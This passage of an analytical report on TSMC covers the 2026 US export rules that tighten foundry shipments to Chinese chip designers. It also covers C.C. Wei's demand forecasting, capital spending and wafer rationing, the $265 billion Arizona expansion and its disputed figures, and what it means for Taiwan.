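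The packaging conditions matter because the limit applies to the finished chip. If a designer orders dies with 20 billion transistors each, a processor with one die is under the limit, but a processor with two has 40 billion and is over it. A foundry that ships loose dies can't know which the customer will build. If the foundry or an approved company does the packaging, BIS can trust the packager's count of the transistors in the final product. This closes a gap that the Sophgo case exposed, in which a TSMC die ended up inside a multi-chip Huawei processor.

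Designers can avoid the count by becoming approved. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China. A company that is not on the list can be "authorized" for a time. Under the original terms, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it must give the foundry information that includes a form for vetting end users, and the foundry must pass this information on to BIS. TSMC said it lacked this sort of information about end users. Since April 13, 2026, a company has also had to apply for approval, and its authorized status lasts 180 days.

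### The 2026 changes

A chip with fewer transistors than the limit could ship without a license even if a Chinese company had designed it, so a Chinese company that needed more computing power could try to divide the work among several smaller chips.

Washington first dealt with a related problem, the sale of finished processors to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that such sales need a license wherever the subsidiary is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dated from 2023, but its status became unclear when the government retreated from a later rule on AI exports.

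Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the guidance did not deal with front companies that order custom chips from a foundry. On June 8, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked Kessler to close that gap. They wrote that controls a company can avoid by placing an order with TSMC "offer no meaningful protection to American national security". Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported their letter.

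BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, deals mostly with overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also limits the ways to get around the foundry presumption. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It took effect on November 19, 2026, before the public comment period, which runs until January 19, 2027.

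*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews, gives the details for foundries. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, a foundry can no longer overcome the presumption with a transistor count, whether the count is its own or comes from one of the 24 approved packaging companies. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. These designers must be approved or authorized, or obtain a license. Smaller companies without approved status had been the main users of the transistor counts, so the change also affects designers with no connection to China.

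*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes the rule as stopping foundries from relying on the performance a customer states. For the affected designers, the foundry's own measurement no longer counts either. BIS has in effect taken the decision away from the foundry and based it on the designer's ownership and location.

Within days, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers could generally still use the 28- and 40-nanometre nodes for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable and that it doesn't comment on market rumours.

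The earlier measures had left room for the orders it halted. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until November 19, two years after the Commerce Department's order on AI chips. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) also reported that several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using TSMC and Samsung. Those orders may have been legal, since the 2025 rule allowed chips below the transistor limit, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

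Closing that route also burdens Chinese companies that don't design AI chips. The 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are about a decade old, and designers use them for phones, televisions and cars as well as for AI. A Chinese company with a harmless television chip now faces the same presumption as one with an AI accelerator, and it can't ask TSMC to clear the chip by counting its transistors.

TSMC's new guidance also tells staff to look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which companies package their chips and how the chips are shipped. The checks cover orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. A foundry can evidently learn more about where its chips go than TSMC's annual report suggested, at least when it makes the information a condition of the order. A front company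 can still lie about its owners, so there is good reason to keep examining the chip's design too.

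## C.C. Wei as chairman and chief executive: AI demand, US expansion and Taiwan, 2024–2026

C.C. Wei has led TSMC alone since Mark Liu left in 2024, and his hardest decision is how much capacity to build. A new fab takes two to three years, so he has to commit the money before he knows whether AI companies will still want the chips. To estimate demand, he asks both the chip designers that buy from TSMC and those designers' customers, mainly the cloud companies that fill data centers with AI accelerators.

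### How Wei judges demand

In January 2026 an analyst asked Wei about fears of an AI bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," he answered, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC had just set a capital expenditure budget of $52–56 billion for the year, and Wei said careless spending on that scale would be "a big disaster".

Wei had spent three or four months questioning the cloud companies. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and found the companies "very rich". When he asked whether they would have enough electricity, they said they had started planning for it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. He looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems anyway.

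By July he was franker about the limits of asking customers. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Chief executives have to be aggressive, and their plans can't all succeed. If two chip designers each expect to win 60% of the same market, their combined orders come to 120% of it. TSMC therefore makes its own, more careful estimate. It also checks the progress of data center sites, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

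In October, worries about AI financing pushed down Asian chip shares. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that TSMC saw no sign of slowing demand and had sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and data center construction.

These checks are good evidence that customers can pay for the chips and install them, but weaker evidence that people will pay enough for AI services to justify all the data centers. Cloud companies that are short of chips also have an interest in persuading TSMC to build more. When asked in January whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said, "I do not know." In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

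### Forecasts and spending in 2026

In 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for the year's sales twice and its capital spending budget once. In October, it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% and left the spending budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

| Earnings call | Forecast growth in 2026 sales, in US dollars | Capital expenditure budget for 2026 |
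|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| July | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| October | 44% | $60–64 billion |

Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, so the new budget can't explain the higher sales. He said he was buying capacity for 2028 and 2029. In the meantime TSMC has been getting more wafers out of its existing fabs and converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. Wei gave demand as the first reason for the July budget increase and inflation in equipment prices as the second, so not all of the increase buys extra capacity.

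The budget is a record, but it has grown only a little faster than revenue. Capital expenditure was about a third of revenue in both 2024 and 2025. If sales grow by 44% in 2026, the $60–64 billion budget will be 34% to 36% of revenue. Morris Chang increased spending much more abruptly, more than doubling it in 2010. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts capital expenditure of $85 billion and UBS forecasts $90 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

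In January, Wei said that TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators would grow at an average annual rate in the mid-to-high 50s percent from 2024 to 2029. Growth of 55% a year would make that revenue about nine times as large by 2029, and growth of 58% would make it almost ten times as large. TSMC expected its total revenue to grow by about 25% a year over the same period, which would roughly triple it.

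If accelerators brought in 15% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, the two rates together imply that they would bring in about 44% in 2029. The 15% is an assumption, set somewhat below the high-teens share TSMC gave for 2025. TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, so accelerator revenue would grow from $13.5 billion to about $121 billion, nearly as much as the company's total revenue in 2025.

Revenue can grow ninefold with a smaller increase in the number of chips, because wafers made on newer nodes cost more. Computing power could still grow more than ninefold because, according to Wei, each recent generation of Nvidia chips has performed two or three times as well as the one before.

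The forecast for total revenue already looks low. After growth of 36% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, TSMC would need to grow only about 16% a year to reach the forecast level for 2029. Wei said only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" when an analyst asked in July for a new figure for AI accelerators.

### Whether TSMC builds too little

At the annual shareholders' meeting in June 2026, Wei attributed chip demand to growing use of AI by consumers, businesses and governments (Reuters, *TSMC boss upbeat on outlook as AI boom shows no sign*, 2026). He told reporters afterwards that the year's growth was "insane" and that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck". Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026) reported that TSMC was short of equipment to make advanced chips because the equipment makers were short of components. Wei expected supply and demand to balance eventually,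 because he thought nobody in the supply chain would want a third year of shortages.

He has since become less sure. In October he said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their requests, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). 박 reported that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

Analysts have pressed Wei on whether this is too cautious. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs pointed out in January that the use of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, was growing by 15% a quarter. That compounds to about 75% a year, well above the growth TSMC forecast for accelerator revenue. Wei answered that better chips process more tokens, which is a fair objection to the comparison, but he also agreed that TSMC's wafers were still the bottleneck.

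TSMC's spending record supports the critics. The company spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025: about $30 billion in 2023, $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Spending was therefore flat in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC paid for much of the capacity available in 2026. It had far less evidence of lasting AI demand then than it has now, but its budgets were too small for the demand that followed.

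TSMC also benefits from a moderate shortage. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said in January that high use of the fabs supported profits, and he linked it to disciplined capacity planning. Gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the harm from building too little falls on AI companies, which have to wait for chips, while building too much leaves TSMC with idle fabs.

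The second risk is serious, as TSMC learned after the internet bubble burst. A customer can reduce its orders within months, but a fab has no other use. More wafers would not have solved the whole problem. Memory has also been scarce, and Wei said in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, because dies that Intel packages can still come from TSMC's wafers.

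Wei thinks that a long shortage wouldn't quickly drive TSMC's customers to competitors, as it would in most markets, because a designer needs about five years to learn another foundry's technology, test it and reach high volume. He said that changing foundries is not like "buying milk from 7-Eleven". This delay gives TSMC time to correct a low estimate of demand, but it also weakens the pressure to avoid one.

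TSMC's caution has probably limited AI computing power in 2026 and will do so in 2027, though by less than the wafer shortage alone suggests. Its current budgets look much less cautious. Nobody will know whether they were too large or too small until the new fabs open in 2028 and 2029.

### Prices and who gets the chips

TSMC could charge much more during a shortage. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, but said he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because customers could not survive it. Huang had said in January that price increases in recent years only covered the rising cost of equipment, materials and labor. One analyst estimated that the average price of a TSMC wafer had risen about 20% in each of the last two years, although part of that came from customers moving to more expensive nodes.

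TSMC doesn't raise prices enough to bring demand down to supply, so it has to ration. Wei said TSMC works with customers to divide its wafers between AI accelerators and the general-purpose processors that AI agents increasingly need, which use the same advanced nodes. How TSMC allocates wafers therefore affects which companies can expand, whereas in an auction that would depend on buyers' budgets. Restraint on prices also helps TSMC keep the trust that Chang considered essential to a foundry.

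### From $165 billion to $265 billion in Arizona

In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. By January 2026 it had bought a second large piece of land nearby. On July 16, 2026, Wei announced another $100 billion for advanced packaging and several fabs at 2 nanometres and below, bringing the total to $265 billion. He thought the money would pay for at least four more plants.

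Wei told analysts in July that TSMC had a plan for the $265 billion but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand. The sum equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide capital expenditure at its 2026 rate.

TSMC's US investment total became unclear on December 4, 2026, when Wei and President Donald Trump broke ground for the fifth fab. Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said that this made $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported the $100 billion as new money. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that its official investment "remains US$265 billion". A White House official still repeated the higher figure, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The next day the White House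 published that figure again and called the investment the largest foreign direct investment in US history, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

TSMC's figure is preferable because it matches the July announcement and because the company, which has to spend the money, has no obvious reason to understate it. Job estimates also differ. Wei spoke of 18,000 jobs at TSMC, 40,000 in construction and 20,000 indirect ones, while the White House counted more than 100,000 direct jobs.

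### What Arizona makes now

The full plan has 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research center, but only one fab is producing chips in volume. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the dates for most of the others, and TSMC reported the fourth fab's status on its January call.

| Plant | Technology | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
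| Second fab | N3 | Building complete; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not stated | TSMC was applying for construction permits in January 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Not stated | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026; no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction work began in 2026; no production date |

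Wei told investors in October that the second fab would start production in the third quarter of 2027, Wallstreetcn reported. That is in the earlier half of the period shown in the table and before the 2028 date TSMC gave when it signed its CHIPS Act terms.

The first fab is already making chips, and Apple expects more than 100 million from it in 2026. For AI accelerators, the packaging plant matters as much as the next fab, but TSMC hasn't said which chips the plant will package.

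Expansion abroad also reduces TSMC's profitability. Huang expects it to lower gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, which would be $3.5–5.3 billion a year on 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. TSMC can afford this while demand is strong. Introducing its 2-nanometre technology, which has little to do with Arizona, lowered gross margin by another 3 to 4 points in the second half of 2026.

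### Texas and Terafab

In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was considering production outside Arizona and had sent a team to assess Texas. He also said TSMC was discussing a collaboration with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in the state, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported. Several arrangements were possible, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used.

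That condition protects TSMC's manufacturing methods, which a new competitor would most want to learn. A deal could also give TSMC extra capacity instead of a possible rival, and Wei said in October that he didn't want to leave business to others. Any plant in Texas would be separate from the $265 billion Arizona plan and would need its own approvals.

### TSMC and the US government

Wei says TSMC decides where to build based on its customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support". Most of its large AI customers are American, and they have asked for chips made in the United States. The US government awarded TSMC grants and loans in 2024 and has also helped it with permits. In July Wei said TSMC receives other support "although we don't announce it", but he did not say what it was.

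The Trump administration has treated the investment as its own achievement, and the Commerce Department itself announced the extra $100 billion in July. TSMC has good reasons to go along with this, since Wei listed tariff policy among the risks for 2026 and the Commerce Department still hasn't announced an outcome in the Sophgo case. TSMC is probably building so much in Arizona because of customer demand, but politics may explain why Wei presented a five-month-old pledge again with the president beside him.

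### What stays in Taiwan

TSMC is building faster in Taiwan than abroad. It plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six elsewhere, according to Yicai. Wei said in January that most of the new capacity was going to Taiwan because TSMC could progress fastest near its existing operations. His main worry about Taiwan was whether it would have enough electricity.

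The newest technology also starts in Taiwan. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025, and production in Arizona is due to follow by the end of the decade. The next node, A14, is due in 2028. TSMC plans to bring it to Arizona eventually but has given no year.

TSMC expects the Arizona site, once complete, to have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond. This would give American customers some protection against a blockade of Taiwan or a war. If every advanced fab were in Taiwan, a conflict could stop the supply of the best AI chips, and replacing that supply would take years. The Arizona fabs could keep producing some of these chips, and the United States would have trained workers and working fabs from which to expand.

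The Arizona site still offers little protection against the loss of TSMC's production in Taiwan. If a conflict cut off the island in 2027, Arizona would have N4 and perhaps the first N3 chips, but no packaging plant there has an opening date. Even if the site were finished, customers would lose most of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, and Arizona would have to operate without the Taiwanese engineers and researchers who develop each new node.

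TSMC's US expansion could weaken the "Silicon Shield" that Liu discussed in 2021, because the United States would have less to lose by staying out of a conflict over Taiwan. Supporters of the Arizona fabs can reply that chips were never the only reason to defend Taiwan, and that customers who feel safer may keep buying from a Taiwanese company instead of helping to fund a rival.

With a planned American share of 30%, Taiwan will probably lose little protection for the rest of this decade. The United States would still stand to lose some 70% of its supply of the most advanced chips, which gives it a very strong reason to prevent a war. That reason would weaken if Arizona received new nodes at the same time as Taiwan, or if a Texas site raised the American share much further, although either change would make the American chip supply more secure.

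### After Wei

Wei is both chairman and chief executive, posts that Chang divided between Liu and Wei in 2018. When Liu left, Wei had been chief executive for six years and could become chairman as well. Wei's own departure would leave both posts open at once. The board could then appoint one person to both or divide them again.

Wei's successor may have to deal with the results of many of his decisions. The fabs TSMC is paying for in 2026 will reach volume production in 2028 and 2029, and the third Arizona fab may do so even later. TSMC also plans to wait until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV, a new generation of machines for printing the finest circuits, although some competitors are adopting it sooner. Wei says the technology will be mature by then and cheap enough for volume production.
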